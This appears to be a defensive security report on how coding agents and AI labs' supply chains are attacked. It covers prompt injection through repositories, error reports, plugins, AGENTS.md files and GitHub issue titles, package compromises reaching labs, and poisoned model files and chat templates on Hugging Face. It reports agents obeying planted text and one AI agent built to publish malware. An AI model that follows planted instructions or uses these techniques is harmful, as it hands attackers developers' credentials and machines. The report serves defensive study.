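- TrustFall, which Adversa AI published in May 2026, uses settings files inside a repository to start a program as soon as the developer accepts a prompt to trust the folder. Adversa AI says an older version of Claude Code's prompt warned about such programs, but the newer one doesn't. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* lists Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI as the other three.
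- NomShub, a chain of flaws in the AI code editor Cursor, did begin with planted text that steered the agent. It gave an attacker lasting access once a developer opened a malicious repository, as Underhill (2026), in *NomShub Vulnerability Chain Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Coding Tools*, reported in April.
- In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) described eight flaws in seven coding agents. They allowed settings for Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, to run an attacker's commands. Vendors had not patched four of the eight at publication.

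Vendors and researchers disagree about who should prevent this. In February 2026 Mindgard, a security company, reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents treat one approval of a folder as approval of every later change to it, by any contributor. All three companies decided this was not a bug and closed the reports, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Their position was reasonable, since running a stranger's code is dangerous with or without an agent. But Datadog Security Labs points out that a project can hide executable code in many places, and an attack can succeed if a reviewer misses just one. Review is harder still when an agent chooses the repositories itself and opens dozens in a day.

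### Error reports and tool results

Planted text can also reach an agent through a tool that its user trusts. Tenet Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry carry a public key so that visitors' browsers can report crashes, and an outsider can use the same key to submit a false report. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the planted report and ran the recommended code with the developer's full permissions.

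Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets, with an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with usable public keys, which means they were exposed to the attack but not necessarily compromised.

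It is not entirely clear whether the 100 are agents or companies. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents in controlled testing, with confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports more than 100 companies. Either way, this is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researcher's own laptop, because some of the agents belonged to other organisations.

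Tenet's 85% success rate is far above the single-digit rates in the Gray Swan competition. Tenet used an attack it had already found to work, whereas the competition counted every failed attempt. The task probably helped too, because a recommended fix from an error tracker is normal input for an agent fixing errors, and following the planted instructions was close to what the user wanted.

Tenet notified Sentry on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter. The filter may block known wording, but Sentry can't easily stop agents from treating a report as a command. Anthropic's account of the crashing training jobs shows that lab agents do similar debugging work. However, a training cluster's logs normally come from inside the lab, so an outsider would not have a public way to submit text to them, as Sentry provides.

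### Plugins

A plugin adds abilities to a coding agent and may contain text as well as code. Red Hat (2026) explains that Claude Code loads a plugin's skill files into the model's context, where they become part of the model's instructions. A plugin can also connect the agent to an outside server, and the server's owner can change what the server returns without altering the plugin or triggering a review.

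A marketplace can stop a plugin from changing after review by pinning it to one version, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint. On September 17, 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled these pins. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had respected the pin. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user.

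AIR Security notified the four vendors in June, and their responses differed. Anthropic confirmed a fix on June 17, but Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in Anthropic's release notes. AIR Security verified OpenAI's fix on August 12, and OpenAI listed the change publicly. Google said it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users. When AIR Security published, it knew of no fix for Copilot.

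The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, for instance through a stolen account or a dishonest maintainer. Getting that control is harder than opening a GitHub issue. A lab that installs plugins only from its own reviewed copies would probably have avoided this attack, since an outsider couldn't alter those copies.

### Friendly Fire

An agent that checks whether repositories can be trusted can't follow the advice to open only trusted ones. AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, designed Friendly Fire, the attack on auto mode mentioned earlier, to target agents doing this kind of work. The institute wanted to challenge US initiatives to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence.

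The researchers added misleading documentation and a disguised malicious program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents mistook the program for one of the project's security tools and ran it, which let the attacker run code on the machine.

The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't come from the official library, and in some Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Even then, both models missed the danger and ran the program. The researchers report repeated successes but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

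The attack fell outside both companies' security disclosure policies. AI Now Institute contacted Anthropic and OpenAI anyway and offered to help them reproduce it.

The AI Now Institute recommends that no agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. A lab that followed this strictly would have to give up much of what its agents now do. A milder remedy would be to review outside code on an isolated machine that holds no keys. The institute doubts that this is enough, because sandboxes have flaws of their own, but its demonstration ended once the program ran, without any attempt to escape a sandbox. We don't yet know how well a properly isolated reviewer would hold up. This matters for labs that check outside software before copying it to an internal mirror, because an agent doing that checking would be the first to read any hostile material.

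### How far the attacks reached

| Case | Product | What the agent could do | What the attacker reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, June 2025 | ChatGPT Codex | Run code and contact listed domains | The agent's cloud machine | OpenAI closed the report |
| Guan, 2025–26 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot | Respond to GitHub activity with keys and tokens | Control of the agent | Bounties from all three, no advisories |
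| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Assistants using Microsoft's server | Act with a developer's permissions | Data and pipelines in other projects | No fix reported by July 22 |
| Novee, August 2026 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex | Run automated jobs in vendors' repositories | Credentials and code execution | All three vendors made fixes |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | Claude Code | Set up a project on a developer's machine | The developer's access and keys | None reported |
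| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | Fix errors with a developer's permissions | Code execution on developers' machines | Sentry added a filter |
| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Gemini CLI | Install and update plugins | Code execution through a changed plugin | Two fixes, one product retired, no Copilot fix reported at disclosure |
| Friendly Fire, summer 2026 | Claude Code, Codex | Review code and run commands | Code execution on the agent's machine | Outside both vendors' policies |

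Vendors were more willing to fix faults in ordinary software, such as an unchecked fingerprint, than to accept responsibility for an agent that acted on malicious text. Guan's bounties are a partial exception. The difference is understandable, because a company can repair a program in a week but can't guarantee how a model will respond to such text. A fully updated product may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks that its maker considers out of scope.

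Of the five links, these cases give the most direct evidence on whether an agent follows planted text and what it can reach afterwards. They give less evidence on whether an agent would find such text by itself, because the researchers usually pointed the agent at it, though Agentjacking is a partial exception. Plugin4Shell and TrustFall show that outside code can run, but not that a model will follow an outsider's instructions.

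An attacker who has a developer's credentials can reach whatever those credentials open. On many laptops that would be source code and cloud accounts. At a lab it could include training storage, unless the lab keeps those permissions separate. The demonstrations left later safeguards almost untested. The Azure DevOps and Friendly Fire cases show that planted text can mislead an agent that reviews other people's code, which is a reason not to make such an agent the only reviewer. But neither team tried to get a harmful change approved, and no one tested how long such a change would survive in a training pipeline.

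None of these demonstrations reached a training cluster, training dataset, checkpoint or evaluation at a lab. Novee's came nearest, but stopped at the vendors' GitHub repositories. Anthropic's analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, limited the exposure to "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". An ordinary API key lets its holder send requests to a model but not change its weights. Google described a more serious possible harm to Gemini CLI, "supply chain compromises", meaning an attacker might have tampered with software that others download.

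The lack of a demonstration against a training system is only weak evidence that such systems are safe. Outside researchers can buy a coding agent or open an issue on a public repository, but they can't lawfully test a lab's private cluster without permission.

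## Recorded attacks on agents and software packages

Recorded attacks can reveal things that outside researchers can't lawfully test without a lab's permission. In at least two recorded cases, planted text apparently led a coding agent to act for an attacker. More often, attackers relied on stolen credentials or malicious packages, and some of those attacks reached AI labs or a company that supplies them with training data. None of the victims discussed here has reported that an attacker changed its datasets or models.

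### Planted instructions on the open web

An agent can only follow planted text that it comes across. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much of this text there is by searching 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive.

The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, many of them variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked which matches were addressed to a machine. The reviewers labelled similar matches in groups and kept 12,075.

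Those 12,075 instances were on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000, across only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The site's own operator had added the text in 81% of cases. Less than 2% were in comments or other user posts, so the study found few cases of strangers leaving instructions on someone else's site.

To describe what the text was for, the team added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. An instance can have more than one aim:

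| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the text targets crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, and many of the people who wrote it are defending their own work. Only 157 instances contained commands, such as one to delete a database, and another 13 were attempts to obtain data. Together they appeared on at most 151 pages, or about one page in eight million even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl. A few texts contain demands that a model delete its own training data, which an agent with write access to a lab's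 storage might be able to do.

The researchers also tested whether the planted text works. They took 100 texts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed it in 5 of their 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted text but still followed it.

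Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers. A fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, and this accounts for part of the gap. The models had no tools, so the worst possible outcome was a bad summary.

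Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, text in other languages, and pages that show planted text only to AI agents. It would also miss most false statements like those in the Amazon benchmark. The study's finding that 99% of instances are instructions for a model to abandon its task therefore partly reflects the search terms. Coding agents also spend much of their time reading documentation, repositories and bug reports, where planted text could be more or less common than on the web as a whole.

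Google ran a similar scan and also found that most of its matches were educational material. The scan used an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious instances rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using published research at scale, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

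The two scans suggest that an agent reading ordinary web pages will rarely encounter text designed to make it do damage. They provide much less evidence about text written for a particular lab's agents and placed where those agents are likely to look.

### Two agents that followed planted text

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an attack on one of the company's customers. A coding agent on the customer's machine tried to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious, and Forever Security's monitoring software blocked it. The instruction to install it came from AGENTS.md, a file that looked like ordinary engineering notes, in the Downloads folder where someone had started the agent. Coding agents look for a file with this name when they start and treat its contents as instructions from the project's owner.

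Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. When the news site BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved a test file without asking but showed a notification. Brave asked first (David 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). This is a plausible route, but there is no evidence that the attacker used it.

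It is also unclear how much damage the package would have done. David describes it as part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the planted file relied on a tool that exists only on Macs.

Forever Security then tested the attacker's file on an isolated machine. Codex followed the file's instructions and ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, although all but one of the successful runs seem to have used a harmless substitute for the attacker's program. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different file that Forever Security wrote made it leak a login token in about half of attempts. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures, including its estimate that about half of its customers run coding agents in their Downloads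 folders.

If the company's account is right, an agent in everyday use read an attacker's text and obeyed it, and only a separate program stopped the installation. Engineers at a lab would more often start an agent inside a repository, where colleagues review changes to instruction files. But a working folder where agents download outside material would have the same weakness as the Downloads folder.

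The other case, which went further, involved Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to sort the issues that people open on its GitHub repository. Claude could run commands while reading them. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that Claude had permission only to read the code, but its job shared a cache (a store of files kept for reuse) with the job that built nightly releases. An attacker who controlled Claude's job could use the cache to take over the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing Cline's software.

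The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, and Cline didn't address the report until he published his findings on February 9. The company then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the token that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

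*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub issue with planted text in its title, though Cline does not name the issue through which the token leaked. The altered release was available for about eight hours and, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), was downloaded about 4,000 times. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages.

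The attacker had added a single instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline compared every npm package from the period with its source code, checked its other releases against its build records, and found no other unauthorised version. Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing keys, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

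This is probably the closest public parallel to the attack this report considers. An agent read a stranger's text, followed the instructions in it and reached something that a job with more privileges relied on. No reviewer checked the change, and the altered software stayed available for hours. A person still had to use the stolen token, and the target was a developer tool, not a model. But a lab could easily make the same mistake, because an agent with read-only access to a training repository may still share a cache with the jobs that build from it.

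### Attacks that didn't depend on fooling a model

In July 2025 an attacker added a destructive prompt to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code would have prompted Amazon's AI tool to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running, so it is unknown whether the model would have followed the prompt.

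A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that they had opened a pull request with commands in its title, which one of Nx's automated checks ran as code. This let them steal the project's npm token. For four hours, anyone who installed the affected versions received a program that searched their machine for secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub. The program also tried to use AI tools on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) calls this one of the first documented attacks on a software supplier to do so.

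The Nx and Cline attacks both began with a title that anyone could write. An ordinary script ran the Nx title as code, whereas a model read the Cline title and acted on it, so removing AI from the process would have protected Cline but not Nx.

An agent may have helped to create the Nx flaw, however. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a personal blog post, notes that the change that introduced the vulnerable check was labeled as generated by Claude Code. If the label is accurate, the agent made the mistake without anyone having to plant text, and the people who approved the change missed it.

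These weaknesses are familiar in open-source software. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces several attacks to automated jobs that ran outsiders' input with too many permissions, and repeatedly lists stolen long-lived credentials as a contributing factor. Nx and Cline had both relied on long-lived npm tokens and dropped them afterwards.

Other attackers put malicious code where developers look for AI tools. On October 29, 2026, a backdoored Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor and stayed there for about 11 hours. The extension gathered information about the user's machine and tried to open a connection that would let an attacker control the machine remotely (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*).

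Google Cloud describes a project settings file that makes a code editor download and run a program when a developer opens the folder. An analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracks. Real attackers therefore use settings files much as Adversa AI did in its TrustFall demonstration. Malicious models and datasets on model hubs pose a similar problem.

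### Packages that reached labs and a data supplier

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes.

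One of the victims was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Mercor said it moved promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators.

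The amount of data taken is uncertain. The Record reports that Lapsus$, a criminal group, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that Mercor did not immediately respond to questions about the claim. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reports that about four terabytes were on offer.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while checking whether the attackers had seen its proprietary training data. These public statements all concern theft rather than changes to training data. In principle, an intruder who can edit a supplier's files could also alter the data before a lab receives it, without using an agent. Controls on the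 lab's own agents wouldn't help in that case, so the lab would need to check the data on arrival.

Compromised packages have also affected OpenAI twice. On March 31, attackers hijacked the npm account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two versions containing a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an automated job OpenAI uses in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of those versions. Signing lets a Mac verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates, although it said in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that it had found no evidence that attackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

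The second compromise, in May, went further than the first. Malicious versions of TanStack packages, another set of JavaScript tools, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware stole credentials from some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. The company and an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials or altered software.

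OpenAI had begun introducing protections after the Axios incident, including a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly published packages. The two devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

Even a signed package could have been unsafe. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that TanStack's own release system published the malicious versions after the attackers' code took it over. Nx used records of which system published a package to recognise the fake versions of its software, but such records are less useful when attackers control that system.

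The same campaign reached Mistral AI, a French lab. LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned that anyone who had installed and used version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package should treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. Mistral's own software could have carried the attack to its customers, including any that train models.

The TanStack case is the most relevant of these to training infrastructure, because outside code got from a public registry into a leading lab's private repositories. OpenAI doesn't say what those repositories contained apart from credentials and certificates, or whether the employees could change training code. Its notice doesn't mention datasets, checkpoints or evaluations. The company's statement that its intellectual property was safe probably covers them, but it is about theft at least as much as tampering.

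### The cases by cause

Many of the attacks combined two causes, typically a stolen credential that allowed the attacker to publish malicious code.

| Case | How the attacker got in | Did planted text persuade a model? | What the attack reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Token with too much access | No, the code containing the prompt failed | A public release |
| Nx, August 2025 | Unsafe automated check, then a stolen token | Not to get in | Public releases and users' secrets |
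| Cline, February 2026 | Planted text, then a stolen token | Yes, by an outside account | A public release |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Stolen credentials, then a malicious package | No | Mercor's data, to an unconfirmed extent |
| Axios and OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacked account, then a malicious package | No | An app-signing job |
| TanStack and OpenAI, May 2026 | Hijacked release system, then a malicious package | No | Two devices and some internal repositories |
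| Forever Security's customer, October 2026 | Unknown | Yes, by the company's account | Nothing, because monitoring software blocked it |
| Cursor extension, October 2026 | Malicious extension in the marketplace | No | Users' machines |

None of the attacks that reached labs or their supplier depended on planted text changing a model's behavior. For now, restricting which packages a lab's machines can install and using short-lived credentials would probably prevent more of the recorded harm than making models more resistant to planted text. That could change as companies give agents more automated jobs like Cline's.

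### Which attacks become public

Victims choose what to disclose, and their first accounts can be incomplete. In its original bulletin on Amazon Q, AWS wrote that someone had attempted an unapproved code change and that no end users had been affected. Two days later, it updated the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. The news site 404 Media had reported the attack before AWS published anything, according to CyberInsider (2025). Cline, too, acted only after Khan went public. A company's finding of "no evidence" of tampering is only as reliable as its records, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

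Security companies have the opposite incentive, since alarming cases help sell their products. Forever Security, JFrog and Socket (which published the analysis by Gooding and colleagues) report cases that might otherwise stay unknown. But Forever Security's case, for example, rests mainly on its own account of an unnamed customer.

The known attacks were also easy to notice. The person behind the Amazon Q attack claimed to be exposing "AI security theater" and presumably wanted attention. The Nx attackers posted stolen secrets in public, and the altered version of Cline installed a program that users could see. Someone trying to influence a model would have good reason to avoid being noticed. Cline could also compare its releases with the source code, file by file. A lab can check a dataset this way only if it has kept a trustworthy record of what the dataset should contain.

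The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no one has successfully tampered with training. Suppose, for illustration, that labs had a 10% chance of detecting and disclosing each successful attack. After ten such attacks, there would still be about a 35% chance that none had become public.

A less worrying explanation for the silence is that most of the package attacks described here seem to have aimed at credentials or data, which criminals can sell or use immediately. Altering a model takes more knowledge and patience, and the reward is less certain. A government might have the patience, but the group that Google blames for the Axios attack compromised a package used worldwide, and nothing public suggests it was after OpenAI's models.

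## Scans and incidents on model and dataset hubs

Labs download models and datasets as well as software packages. Researchers compare open models with their own, use them to filter or generate training data, and train and test models on public datasets. Much of this comes from model hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, and anyone with an account can add another.

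A download can do harm in two ways. Opening it may run code with the permissions of whoever opened it, or it may open safely but contain poisoned training examples or text planted for an agent to read. A defence against one kind of harm often doesn't prevent the other.

### What each format permits

A pickle file stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the risky instructions into three groups: those that import a function or object from the Python software on the machine, those that call it, and those that alter existing objects. Ordinary models need such instructions to rebuild their layers. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file may import, so a file can also call one that runs system commands. These commands run while the file loads, before anyone has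 used the model. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns users about this risk.

Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format as a safer alternative, and its files contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header giving the name, type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. As Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the loader also rejects any file with more or less data than its header declares, so an attacker can't append a hidden program.

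GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, also stores data rather than instructions for rebuilding objects, but its loaders ignore anything after the last tensor, so data can be hidden there. A GGUF file also includes a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The template normally can't reach the operating system, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. Models in safetensors format come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so they can carry hidden instructions too.

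A repository may also include Python code for loading an unusual model. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run such code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this setting and a similar one, trust_repo, as a critical security concern for model-sharing platforms.

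Datasets used to carry the same risk, because Hugging Face's datasets library could run a loading script supplied with the data. Hugging Face removed that feature in 2025, and most datasets on the hub are now plain tables, text or images. The remaining danger is mostly in the data itself. For example, an agent that cleans bug reports has to read them, including any planted text. A scanner that looks for dangerous code won't find planted text or poisoned examples.

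### What scanners flag and what they miss

In one of the earliest large scans, in early 2024, the security company JFrog flagged around 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Another, Protect AI, scanned more than 400,000 models in the same period and found 3,354 that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Hugging Face has since added Protect AI's scanner to its own, according to its *Hub documentation*, and now shows JFrog's results too.

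By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about one model in 27 if each repository holds one. Most of these alerts probably don't involve an attacker. By contrast, ReversingLabs reported that year that it had found two malicious pickle models on the hub, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

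Qin and colleagues checked how reliable such alarms are. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected the "unsafe" files by hand and found all 21 harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a legitimate Python function that attackers also use.

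The team also inspected 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no result, and again found nothing malicious. They did not manually check the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the study doesn't show how many of those might be malicious.

The researchers then ran three widely used scanners on these 706 harmless files and nine files built to test for attacks:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged, of those scanned |
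|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

People who see alarms on one in four harmless files will soon stop paying attention to them. JFrog claims its own scanner removes 96% of the false alarms on Hugging Face.

The scanners also missed attacks. All three failed to scan seven of the test files, which model-loading software would have opened. ModelScan did scan the other two and passed both as harmless. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face also labelled two malicious test files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their format, Skops.

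Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a pickle file would do without running the risky steps, then has a language model judge whether those steps make sense for rebuilding a model. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious files and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the malicious sample is small. Even if it were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

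A scanner with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner that catches it and wrongly flags 0.7% of the rest will raise about 71 alarms, 70 of them false. A lab could reasonably have someone look at 71 files, but PickleScan, at its false alarm rate, would flag about 2,500.

### Malicious models in 2026

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, who publishes a free tool for checking GGUF files under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one repository in 650,000. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The scan looked only for poisoned chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it could have missed other kinds of malicious models.

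Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last tensor. Their templates were harmless at first, but days later the owner changed them so that the model would prompt its user to run a command that started the hidden program.

The other three, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The agent doesn't have to visit a web page to receive this planted text. The text also appears to come from the developer, so the model is likely to give it more weight. A lab's usual agents would not be affected if they run on the lab's own model and template. The danger is in experiments where an outside model controls an agent that can run commands.

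Antivirus and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

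A larger campaign began in September and targeted servers with the graphics processors used to run AI models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, with over 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat, and after the hub removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

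Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. If so, this is one of the few public clues to how quickly a cluster's owner might catch an intruder. But mining uses a lot of computing power, so it is much easier to spot than a changed file in a dataset.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated systems also download models and attackers can inflate the figures to make a repository look trustworthy. According to Claw Times, a fake OpenAI repository reached 244,000 downloads, but the security company HiddenLayer suspected that the count was inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that "liked" it were automatically generated. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious pickle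 file that had 108 downloads in three days. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it when the researcher found it in March.

In November an AI agent published malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog traced them to ARTEX, an agent built to attack computer systems. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the models were meant to steal passwords and keys from the machines that loaded them. The agent published its own keys by testing the first model on its own machine. Five hours later it uploaded another model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

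### Stolen tokens and abandoned names

These attackers had to get people to download an unfamiliar model. An attacker with a publisher's access token, which works as a password for programs, could instead alter a model that people already use.

In December 2023 Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code. Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 for organisations' accounts. Some gave control over the repositories of well-known open models, including Meta's Llama 2. Lasso showed that it could have changed the models but did not do so, and it did not report that anyone else had.

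In May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and might have read some users' secrets, such as passwords and tokens. The company cancelled some tokens, and its notice did not mention any changes to models or datasets. After a break-in to its internal systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

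An attacker may not need a token if a model's author has deleted their account. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano found in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. If the author had first moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests there, so users might not notice that the old account was gone. Once someone else registered the old name, the redirect stopped and users received that person's model instead.

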